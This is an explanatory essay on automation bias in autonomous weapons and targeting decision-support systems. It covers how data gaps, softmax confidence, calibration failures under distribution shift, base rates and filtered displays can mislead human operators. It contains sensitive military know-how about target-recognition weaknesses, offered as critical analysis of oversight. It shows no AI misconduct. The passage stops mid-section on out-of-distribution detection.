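# Automation bias in autonomous weapons: how missing data can mislead the human operator

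## How people and machines share the decision to attack

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. Both change the work of the operator, the person who supervises the system and can approve, refuse or stop an attack. Operators are often far from the target and get most of their information about it from a screen. If the system lacked data it needed, its output may be wrong, and the operator may accept it anyway. Psychologists call it automation bias when a person gives a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other available evidence warrant.

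Machines have had a part in decisions to attack for decades. *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), notes that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which the US military deployed in the 1980s, could engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically when operators switched that function on. Software that finds targets in bulk is newer. The study follows the spread of the Maven Smart System, an American decision-support system. In 2022, an Army corps using Maven had 20 people do the targeting work that 2,000 had done during the Iraq war in 2003. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command held licences for it.

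### One engagement, from sensor to attack

Suppose a drone with a warhead is searching a stretch of road for military vehicles, and its users have set it to wait for approval before it attacks. In the sensing stage, the drone's camera, perhaps with a thermal sensor, records the ground below. The operator sees video and a map with the drone's position, but sees neither while hills or jamming block the radio link. Even a good picture covers only the part of the road that the camera faces.

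The next step is detection, in which software searches the video for patches that stand out from the background the way vehicles do. When it finds one, it typically draws a box around the patch on the operator's screen. If it misses a vehicle, the screen shows no box and no warning that a vehicle was missed.

The software classifies an object by comparing it with categories learned from earlier examples, such as tank, truck and bus, and picking the one that fits best. (Simpler weapons match the sensor's readings against a stored profile, such as the signal of an enemy radar.) The software usually adds a confidence score, which rates its own answer and which many displays show as a percentage. The operator sees the result, such as "military truck" and "91%", but normally not the examples the software learned from or the other categories that came close.

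All of this reaches the operator through the interface, meaning the screens, controls and software used to watch and direct the system. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sets out the standard three-level account of what an operator needs from the display. The operator must be able to perceive what is there, understand what it means, and project what will happen next. In the drone's case, the operator notices a vehicle, understands that it is a military truck on its way to the front, and expects it to reach a village in two minutes. If the vehicle is labelled wrongly, the operator misunderstands what it is and therefore misjudges what will happen next.

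The operator can then approve the target, reject it or wait for a better look, and may have only seconds to choose. The software has already drawn boxes around some objects and labelled them, so the operator starts from the software's proposal about what is on the road.

If the operator approves, the drone dives at the truck. How long a person can still call off the attack depends on the weapon and the radio link. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the American Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles over an area and then crashes into its target. Earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target after the link failed, although operators mostly piloted them by hand and gave up control only for the final dive. The video from such a weapon ends on impact, so the operator needs another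 source to find out what it hit.

With a decision-support system, the same stages involve more data and more people. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes an illustrative case. Analysts ask the system for targets in their area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military movement. The analysts see a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of collateral damage. One of them picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system returns combinations of platforms and munitions. When news arrives that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already on station. The new option involves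 a larger blast radius. An officer, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. No step requires any of them to open the original intercepts or images, though the listed sources could lead them there.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report, compares the two kinds of system. It divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and choosing the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase. Decision-support systems can contribute to all four, although their use in setting goals is probably still more an aspiration than a practice.

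If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, no one is harmed unless a person believes the output and acts on it. People who use an autonomous weapon therefore do much of their judging beforehand, when they estimate how it will behave in a place and over a period that they cannot fully foresee, while people who use decision support judge each output as it arrives.

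Blanchard and Bruun stress that the comparison is clearer in theory than in practice. In Patriot's manual mode, the operator decides whether to fire at a selected target, while in its "auto-fire" mode the system engages that target independently. Changing the setting therefore moves the same machine from one category towards the other. Some experimental programmes have a similar effect by connecting decision-support software to fire-control systems, so that the software cues a weapon for the user. A decision-support system can also become what Blanchard and Bruun call a de facto autonomous weapon without any technical change, if its operators come to approve whatever it recommends.

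Official definitions can also leave it unclear whether a person or a machine selected a target. American policy rests on the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that this American definition is based on what a weapon does, not its physical form. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for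 single tanks that supposedly belonged to it, it is hard to say whether a person selected those targets. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

Researchers also differ on which weapons they call autonomous. For Puscas, a weapon that identifies a target but leaves the decision to attack to a person is not autonomous "per se"; it has some functions with varying degrees of autonomy. Under a definition based on capability, the same weapon is autonomous if it could also attack unaided, even if its users have set it to wait for a person's decision. The choice of term matters for law and arms control, but it matters less to the operator, who sees the same target label on the screen in either case.

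### In the loop and on the loop

Another pair of terms describes the person's role in the decision. A system with a human in the loop waits for approval before it attacks, while one with a human on the loop attacks unless a person stops it. Just Security roughly matches in-the-loop control to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and on-the-loop control to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

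In practice, the difference between having an operator in the loop and on the loop is what happens when the operator does nothing. A distracted or unsure operator holds up the attack when in the loop but lets it go ahead when on the loop. A system with an operator in the loop can hit a wrong target only if somebody approves the attack, so the danger lies in believing a false label. With an operator on the loop, the system can hit a wrong target if nobody objects in time, and an operator who has noticed nothing wrong has no reason to object.

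A manufacturer's description of a weapon does not always settle which arrangement applies. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and the drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage a target the drone has identified, which is control in the loop. The V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, is at the far end of the range, with the least human control. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator, so any human judgement about its use has to come before launch.

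### The argument from missing data

Military leaders often answer worries about these systems by pointing to the person who approves the attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). Cooper's statement covers who decides, but not whether that person can tell when the machine is wrong. A four-step argument holds that the person often cannot when data are missing.

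1. Weapons in combat will often lack appropriate data, meaning data that are complete, relevant, accurate, current and similar to those on which developers built and tested the system.
2. The outputs of these weapons often do not reveal that the data fell short.
3. Operators give those outputs more weight than they deserve.
4. Operators seldom have an independent way to check them.

If all of this holds, human approval will miss many of the errors that missing data cause.

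In *Known Unknowns*, another UNIDIR study, Holland Michel (2021) argues that battlefields are harsh, changeable and full of adversaries. These conditions make it hard to collect good data and lead to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Blanchard and Bruun add that AI can fail in ways its users barely notice, sometimes until it has done serious harm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that operators may over-trust a system's recommendations and that these are hard to verify independently under time pressure.

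Suppose the vehicle on the road in the earlier example is a farm lorry under a tarpaulin, of a make that was missing from the software's training data. The software has no category for it and picks the nearest, so the screen still reads "military truck, 91%". The operator takes the figure as a sign that the software has recognised the vehicle. The only other evidence is the drone's grainy overhead video, in which a covered lorry looks much like an army truck, and the operator approves the attack.

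How much this matters depends on how often each step of the argument holds. Suppose missing data have produced a hundred wrong targets. If the display conceals the problem in 80% of them, the operator is inclined to accept the output in 80% of those, and no independent check is available in 80% of what remains, about 51 get through. With 95% at each step, about 86 get through, and with 50%, 12 or 13. These percentages are invented, but they show that the conclusion depends on every step being true most of the time, and that a large improvement at any one step would weaken it. The argument covers only the errors that approval lets through, not whether an operator working without the machine would make fewer mistakes overall.

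People who study or run these systems dispute each step of this argument, including how far data fall short in actual operations and whether a better display could expose the shortfall. Some evidence suggests that operators distrust machines as readily as they over-trust them. Commanders may also have more sources than the lone operator in the example.

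## What it means for a weapon to lack appropriate data

A weapon lacks appropriate data, or has a data gap, when its data are unfit for the decision at hand. The same data can be enough for one decision but not for another. For example, a thermal image may be enough to tell whether a truck's engine is warm but not to read the markings on its side.

Developers build and test a weapon's software with one body of data, which for a target recogniser is mostly correctly labelled pictures. During an operation, the weapon takes in further data from its sensors and from maps, databases and other records. Either body of data can be deficient. The two can also fail to match even when each is sound, and engineers call this distribution shift.

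*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common data problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and discrepancies between development and deployment. This list groups gaps by what is wrong with the data. Grouping them instead by where they arise gives six kinds and makes it easier to see who could have noticed a gap and what could have closed it.

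### Where gaps arise

Some gaps date from the software's training, when developers had no examples of a situation the weapon would later encounter. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described one in 2021 (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). An experimental target recogniser had been trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it images from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. The recogniser was right about 25% of the time, though its stated confidence was 90%. Armed forces often have plenty of imagery from one angle and very little from others, and Russian or Chinese missiles are harder to photograph than everyday subjects such as pedestrians.

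A sensor may also be unable to record the feature that matters. Loye (1997), a technical adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), pointed out in *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras* that thermal cameras register differences in temperature, not colour. An ordinary red cross on a hospital roof can therefore be missing from a sharp thermal image. International rules on the emblem, reproduced in the British parliamentary record Hansard (1995), recommend painting the red parts over black primer so that infrared instruments can detect them. The weapon's developers cannot apply this remedy themselves, because it depends on whoever paints the roof.

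Even a suitable sensor and well-chosen training data fail if the object is hidden or the picture is poor at the moment of use. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones for Ukraine, said in Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because of camouflage. The same article cites 2024 Pentagon figures for the Maven system, which identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The article gives no rate for human analysts in those conditions, so we cannot tell from these figures how much better a person would have done.

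Records go out of date. In May 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade while trying to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. At the US Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, intelligence officials explained that the main map, from 1997, showed an unidentified building at the target location and the embassy at its former address in old Belgrade. In *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, Tenet (1999) told Congress that, because of poor databases and procedural errors, planners did not realize that the agency's headquarters was elsewhere and that the embassy had moved. People made this mistake without AI, but software using the same records would have made it too.

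Other systems rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the fact that matters. In Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, Holland Michel cites reports that detection systems in Gaza treat regular changes of phone number, combined with other indicators, as a sign that someone is a combatant. But civilians there often change numbers because they lose their phones or their service during the fighting. Even complete, accurate and current phone records can fail to show whether a person is a fighter, and a better sensor would not solve this problem.

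Finally, an enemy can falsify the data. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a hypothetical autonomous scout that reads its location from a nearby phone tower. An adversary feeds the scout false information, and it marks the wrong street as safe for soldiers. False data may be harder to notice than mud on a lens, which can visibly spoil the picture, because a competent adversary makes the data look normal.

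### Random error, group bias and stated uncertainty

Random error varies from one reading to the next, so averaging repeated readings reduces it. Suppose a sensor measures a vehicle's position with a random error of about 10 metres. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent readings, so 25 readings bring it down to about 2 metres. Repetition does not fill a data gap. If the database holds an embassy's old address, every search returns that address, however many times the search is repeated.

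A system is biased against a group when its errors fall systematically on that group. Holland Michel describes a system that identifies threats solely by whether a person carries a gun, and so tends to flag farmers protecting their livestock. A data gap can cause this kind of bias, for instance if the training pictures include no armed farmers. But a gap that leads software to mistake trees for people does not single out any group. And a system with ample data on armed farmers would still be biased if its rule treated everyone with a gun as a threat.

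Systems can also measure some of their own uncertainty and display it. If a navigation unit gives a position to within 15 metres, the operator can allow for that error. When there is a data gap, the displayed margin may itself be wrong, because the software calculates it from the deficient data. Designers can sometimes make the system report a gap, for example by adding a check that warns of a blocked lens, but only if they anticipated the problem.

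Software with a data gap can run exactly as designed, so a routine check for faults will find nothing. Holland Michel goes further, arguing that AI systems "do not fail" because, unless someone has hacked or broken them, they produce what their code and algorithms dictate, and the error belongs to the people who act on the output. This is partly a claim about blame, which others may assign differently.

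### The claim that failures are certain but unforeseeable

In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel traces failures caused by data to the limited sample on which developers build and verify a system. Conflict always produces more variety than the sample contains, so the system eventually encounters data that developers did not prepare it for, and sometimes it fails. Nobody can list all these failures beforehand, because testers could test for any missing condition they were able to describe. In a statement UNIDIR (2021) issued with the report, Holland Michel said that all complex weapon systems fail, but the failure modes of autonomous ones are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

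His example, given to Popular Science, is a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians, because an enemy has deceived it or because its data are bad. Soldiers who act on the rating might not know it was faulty, and in a fast-moving situation they might have no time to check it. Holland Michel warns of "cascading effects" when an error at one stage passes into the next. A low civilian estimate could, for instance, make a larger weapon seem acceptable. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why some outputs are especially hard to check. Soldiers can look again at a wrongly labelled truck in the picture, but an estimate that few civilians are present gives them no particular object to re-examine.

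The word "inevitable" is easier to defend for a whole fleet than for a single mission. Suppose that one mission in a thousand meets an untested condition that causes a failure. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, over 1,000 missions, and above 99% over 5,000. The argument therefore shows that failures will occur, but not that they will be frequent, or more frequent than those of people doing the same work.

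Many of the failures above were foreseeable in general terms. Anyone who knew that the Air Force's software was trained on one missile at one angle could have predicted trouble from another angle, and Simpson introduced the result with an ironic "What a surprise". Officials can likewise foresee that some maps will be out of date without knowing which building has changed hands. People usually cannot foresee the place, object and moment of a particular failure. Spazian and colleagues describe the resulting puzzle about responsibility. It may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a failure that nobody could specifically anticipate, yet knowing that all such systems fail is a reason to anticipate harm.

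### How far testing, synthetic data and more sensors can close the gaps

Measuring rare failures takes a large amount of testing. This weakens the argument that developers can fill a data gap with more tests, more data or better instruments. If a weapon completes n independent trials without failing, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble combat, which is uncertain when there is a data gap.

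Self-driving cars offer a civilian comparison, since companies have run them on public roads for years, mostly without anyone trying to deceive them. A paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, GCSP (2026), attributes the largest category of their crashes to possible false detections, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist and the vehicle behind runs into it. Rear-end collisions of this kind make up 50% of their crashes, compared with about 30% for human drivers. This does not show that self-driving cars are more dangerous overall, because the higher share could partly reflect fewer crashes of other kinds. Despite the years of driving, researchers still do not know what causes the false detections, although some evidence points to shadows.

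More real data would help, but they are hard to collect for weapons. Deng's primer for UNIDIR, *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023), gives the example of a high-altitude drone that gathers only pictures from high angles, which may be largely irrelevant to a drone flying lower. The primer therefore examines synthetic data, which developers generate by computer. Synthetic data can supply rare scenes, fill in readings lost to sensor failure and come already labelled. But they have difficulty reproducing the full physics of the real world, and Deng concludes that they are "not a silver bullet".

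*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Dutch research organisation TNO that measured how much synthetic images help. The researchers trained software to find and name 15 types of military vehicle, using 8 or 24 real photographs of each type. They added renderings of 3D models and pictures from an AI image generator that they had tuned on the same few photographs. In one version, outlines taken from the 3D models guided the image generator. They then tested the software on 449 other real photographs and scored it out of 100 with mAP50, a standard measure that rewards finding the vehicles and labelling them correctly.

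| Training images | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and AI-generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, 3D renderings and AI-generated | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Real, 3D renderings and AI-generated with guiding outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

Software trained on the 3D renderings alone scored only 26.6. Software trained on 8 photographs per type and the best mix of synthetic images did almost as well as software trained on 24 photographs alone. That is a considerable gain for an army that has only a handful of pictures of an enemy vehicle. However, the test was easy, because the test photographs came from the same web collection as the training photographs, mostly showed vehicles close up, and included only the 15 types. The experiment shows that synthetic images can help software recognize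 a known vehicle when photographs are scarce, but it doesn't show what happens when an unknown vehicle appears.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images from reflected microwaves. According to *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), target recognisers trained on simulated SAR images do not generalise well to real measurements. The paper proposes combining two simulators that work on different principles, in the hope that together they cover more of the real variation. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) presents a single simulator, Salsa, as an answer to the mismatch between simulated and real images. But even with a perfect simulator, someone must decide which vehicles to include. The farm lorry under a tarpaulin, which the software in the earlier example misidentified as a military truck, could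 be missing from simulated images for the same reason that it was missing from the photographs.

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research by Dutch and Swedish defence scientists, similarly concludes that varied synthetic images often help more than realistic ones, because variety makes it more likely that real conditions fall within the range the software has learned. But some real-world variation may be inherently unpredictable, so it may not be possible to fully close the gap between synthetic and real images. The review also leaves open why a few real photographs help so much. One possibility is that software trained on synthetic images learns to rely on quirks of those images, and real examples correct this.

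Synthetic data may be more useful for finding gaps in the data than for filling them. Testers can change one condition in a simulated scene, such as the fog or the light, and see when the software starts to make mistakes. They can also simulate scenes too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that researchers have explored this use much less than training, and that the test results are only as reliable as the simulation.

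Additional sensors close some gaps completely. For example, a colour camera mounted beside a thermal one can record a red cross in daylight. But no sensor on the weapon corrects a proxy such as the changed phone number, and an old database entry stays wrong until somebody checks it against what is there now. Spazian and colleagues add that backup measures can make a system more complex or undermine the operator's oversight, because people may rely on the backup instead of checking for themselves. Gaps can also reopen. In its comments on Holland Michel's later work, the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* warns that deceptive enemies can quickly make training data obsolete.

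### Gaps that testing revealed and gaps that nobody knows of

Testing reveals some gaps and misses others. Whether a gap is known matters more to the operator than where it arose. Popular Science gives the example of a targeting camera that sometimes mistakes trees for civilians. If tests reveal the fault, soldiers know to look for it in battle. Commanders can also keep the camera away from woodland, or require a second source before anyone acts on its reports there.

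Knowledge of a flaw in a weapon or its data is useful only if it reaches the operator. Test engineers may record a weakness in a report that no operator reads, and a warning that a record is outdated can also go undelivered. Before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, an analyst's note about the building never reached the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Even a visible fault can go unmentioned. At a presentation in 2020, an executive of a military sensor company boasted that an algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, while the demonstration video marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

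When nobody knows about a gap in the data, the operator has no specific mistake to watch for. The Air Force's testers already knew what was in their images, so they could discover that their software was wrong three times out of four. An operator in combat can't check the software that way. Popular Science gives the example of an infrared sensor that picks up the heat of several radiators standing close together, which the software mistakes for people. If that error never came up in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

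## How missing data turns into a definite answer on the screen

The drone in the earlier example labelled a farm lorry "military truck, 91%". Most image classifiers calculate such percentages in the same way, and this method can give a high percentage to an object that fits none of the software's categories. Other software then filters the result, combines it with data from other sources and draws it on a map. Each of these steps can remove signs that the answer was a guess.

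### A choice among known classes

A classifier first gives an image one raw score for each category it has learned. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Here z_i is the raw score for category i, K is the number of categories, and p_i is the share that category i receives. The shares always add up to 100%.

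Suppose a classifier has only two categories, "military truck" and "civilian truck", and the camera picks up a combine harvester. The harvester has big wheels and high ground clearance, which were more common on military trucks in the training pictures. The software gives it a raw score of 4 for "military truck" and 1 for "civilian truck", then converts the scores to percentages by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Since e^4 is about 54.6 and e^1 is about 2.7, the military share is 54.6 / 57.3, and the screen shows "military truck, 95%".

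Softmax uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 14 and 11 also give 95%, as do −6 and −9. A real army truck might score 14 and 11 because it strongly resembles the trucks in the training pictures. The harvester resembles neither kind very much, yet it gets the same 95%. The percentage means that the image looks far more like a military truck than a civilian one, which can be true of something that looks little like either.

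The formula gives no share to "neither". Traditional classifiers have to put every input into one of the classes they were trained on, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained only to tell cars from trucks. It may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog happens to share some of the features that separate trucks from cars. Dogs are easy to tell from trucks, but the model's training did not require it to learn the difference. Unfamiliar objects do not always get high scores, however. If the harvester had scored 2 and 2, the screen would have shown 50%, and the operator would have had some warning.

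When a recognition network has no training images of an object from a particular angle, it may label the object as something it was trained on from that angle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to recognize 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. The training images showed all 40 types from a shallow angle of 15°, but only 30 of them from a steep angle of 60°. Shaya then tested the network on steep images of the other ten types, and repeated the procedure until every type had been among the missing ten. The network named the missing types correctly 9% of the time and assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 types it had been trained on from the steep angle. Random guessing would have assigned 75% of the images to those 30 types.

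Adding steep images of 30 vehicle types to the training data made the network worse at identifying the other types from that angle. When it had seen no steep images of any type, its accuracy at that angle was 22.4%. Shaya suggests that the network came to treat a steep view as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. It identified those 30 types correctly 69% of the time, so someone who tested it only on them would have thought it fairly competent. Shaya calls the errors "confident misidentifications", but the results count the names the network gave, not its confidence in them.

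### Why calibration does not carry over

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence should be correct. To measure miscalibration, engineers group the system's answers into bands by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. The Air Force recogniser that was right about 25% of the time at a stated confidence of 90% had an error of roughly 0.65 on those images.

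Neural networks are often overconfident after training. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by the same number before softmax. Dividing the harvester's scores by 2 gives 2 and 0.5, and lowers its confidence from 95% to 82%. Engineers choose the number that makes confidence match accuracy on a set of test images, and the correction works well for similar images. But a real truck with the same raw scores as the harvester also gets 82%, because the correction treats familiar and unfamiliar images alike. Calibration is specific to the data used to measure it, so a change in the data can undo it even if the software stays the same.

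*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) measured this with satellite and aerial images. The researchers tested 16 encoders, the parts of a network that turn an image into numbers for a classifier. The average calibration error was about 0.02 on two sets of clear images. Under simulated cloud at the third grade of severity, it rose to 0.25 for encoders trained on everyday photographs and to 0.44 for those trained on satellite and aerial imagery, so specialised training had made overconfidence worse. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several networks counteracted this increase. A third method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

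Other research is more encouraging and indicates that overconfidence under distribution shift is partly a matter of design. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a large 2019 study in which averaged networks stayed calibrated under shift, while corrections applied after training fell short. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that larger models with more training data tend to be more accurate and better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents a training method that had a lower calibration error than most of its rivals at every level of image corruption tested. But these tests used standard collections of images and questions, so they give little idea of how the methods would perform against an opponent's new decoy.

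Calibration checks can also be too easy. In another experiment, Shaya blanked out the vehicles in radar images, and a network still identified the right one of the 40 vehicle types 63% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. The training and test images came from the same places, so the network could use the ground around a vehicle to identify it. When Shaya trained a network in some places and tested it in others, its accuracy fell from 96.8% on fresh images of the training scenes to 22.8% on images of new scenes. Blanking out the background raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, which means that the ground had caused some of the errors. If engineers calibrate a system on images from the training scenes, its confidence will match its accuracy there but will be a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

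According to a 2026 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's image recognition had been trained mainly on data from American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use for monitoring the movement of refugees in Ukraine, and satellite images of the country had to be added to the training data. ARI argues that software used in conditions it wasn't trained for gives confident wrong answers that neither the operator nor the system can reliably flag in real time. In this case people did discover the problem, perhaps because it affected so much of the output. A gap that affects one type of vehicle in fifty would be much harder to notice.

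### Rare targets and false alarms

A system can also become less trustworthy even when every image is clear and every vehicle is familiar, because military vehicles are rarer on the road than in the test. Suppose software detects 95% of military vehicles and flags 5% of civilian ones as military. The table compares a test set that is half military with a road on which 20 vehicles in 1,000 are military.

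| | Test set | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 500 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles | 500 | 980 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 475 | 19 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 95% | 28% |

The software performs equally well in both columns, but most of its alerts on the road are false because there are so many more civilian vehicles to misidentify. For 95% of the alerts on this road to be correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%, or one civilian vehicle in 980.

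Statisticians have long known about this effect, and *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that corrections for it exist. In the simplest, software multiplies the odds behind a score by the ratio of the new base odds to the old ones. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The test set had even odds of a vehicle being military, while the odds on the road are 20 to 980. Multiplying 19 by 20/980 gives odds of 0.39, or a probability of 28%, the same as in the table. Somebody has to supply the share of military vehicles on that road at that time, which is often what the operator is trying to find out.

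### From a score to a symbol on a map

Detection software usually produces about a thousand candidate boxes for each image. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software then discards every candidate that scores below a threshold, which engineers usually set where the software performs best on familiar test images. With a threshold of 50%, the software discards a candidate that scores 49% and keeps one that scores 51%. If the display shows boxes without scores, the operator cannot tell the candidate at 51% from one at 99%.

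The system may next combine the image with other sources, a step known as fusion. Agreement between sources justifies more confidence if they are independent. Suppose a vehicle is initially 50% likely to be hostile, and a camera image and a database entry would each raise that to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two are independent, the software can multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. But if an analyst wrote the database entry after looking at the same camera's pictures, the entry adds nothing and the right figure is still 80%, even though the operator sees two agreeing sources in both cases.

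In the report for the ICRC on decision support, Holland Michel points out that combining sources that each have their own inaccuracies can increase the total uncertainty. No single number can express all of it, because uncertainty about an object's position is a different kind from uncertainty about its speed. A map symbol usually shows neither. Early in the Iraq war, American forces often used strike coordinates that were accurate only to within 100 metres. A circle of that radius covers about three hectares, enough for a block of houses, but a map symbol marks a single point. Designers could draw the circle instead, though people may not use it well.

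A label can also present a measurement as a conclusion. The same report describes SKYNET, an American data-analysis program that rated a well-known journalist as more likely to belong to al-Qaeda than many of the group's members. The rating was based on the journalist's location and phone use, which resembled those of members because reporters travel to meet the people they write about. Someone who saw only the rating would not have known what data it was based on.

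Some planned systems would link every step from finding a target to choosing how to attack it, and leave a person to approve or reject a single recommendation. Suppose the software assigns a 95% probability that an object is a truck, 95% that such a truck is military, 80% that it belongs to the enemy and 90% that it is still where the camera last recorded it. If each probability assumes that the earlier conclusions are true, the chance that all four are true is about 65%. A recommendation that displays only the 95% for "military" leaves out most of the roughly 35% chance that at least one conclusion is wrong.

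### When the screen is empty

An empty screen may mean that the area is empty. It may also mean that an object was under a net, that the camera was pointing elsewhere, or that the software detected something and filtered it out. Holland Michel notes that if a sensor cannot detect hidden objects, their absence from the data does not prove that they are absent from the area. Uncertainty about objects missing from the data is also among the hardest kinds to display, because there is nothing on the screen to attach a warning to.

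Training makes this worse for unfamiliar objects. Developers train a detector to find objects in its categories and to ignore everything else as background. Montoya and colleagues found that a detector trained on driving scenes drew no box in 59% of one set of unfamiliar photographs. In their wider tests, objects that resembled a known category were easier to find but also more likely to be mislabelled, while very different objects mostly went unnoticed. A weapon's software might similarly label a civilian lorry as a military one and draw nothing around an improvised shelter full of people.

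The absence of an alert can also look more reliable than it is. On the road in the table, the software leaves 932 vehicles unflagged, and only one of them is military. If camouflage cuts the detection rate from 95% to 45%, the software misses 11 of the 20 military vehicles and leaves 942 vehicles unflagged. Yet 98.8% of those unflagged vehicles are still not military, so an operator who checked a few dozen of them would probably find nothing wrong.

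Some systems also hide the material an operator would need for such a check. Holland Michel describes plans for displays that show only the vehicles in an area whose behaviour fits a "relevant" pattern. Remote sensors can save bandwidth by sending only the parts of a recording in which software has found something. The operator then never receives the footage that might contain any object the software missed.

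Machines can make the same mistake when they act on their own outputs. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (Cummings, 2026) describes a 2023 accident in San Francisco in which another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. Its camera had detected her and its accelerometers had registered the collision. But the car had no sensor that could detect anything beneath it, and its software no longer detected her. It then drove to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

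### Software that recognises unfamiliar inputs

Engineers have tried for years to make software flag inputs unlike its training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. The simplest method flags an image when its highest softmax percentage falls below a cut-off. This method assumes that unfamiliar objects get low percentages, so it would not flag the harvester at 95%.

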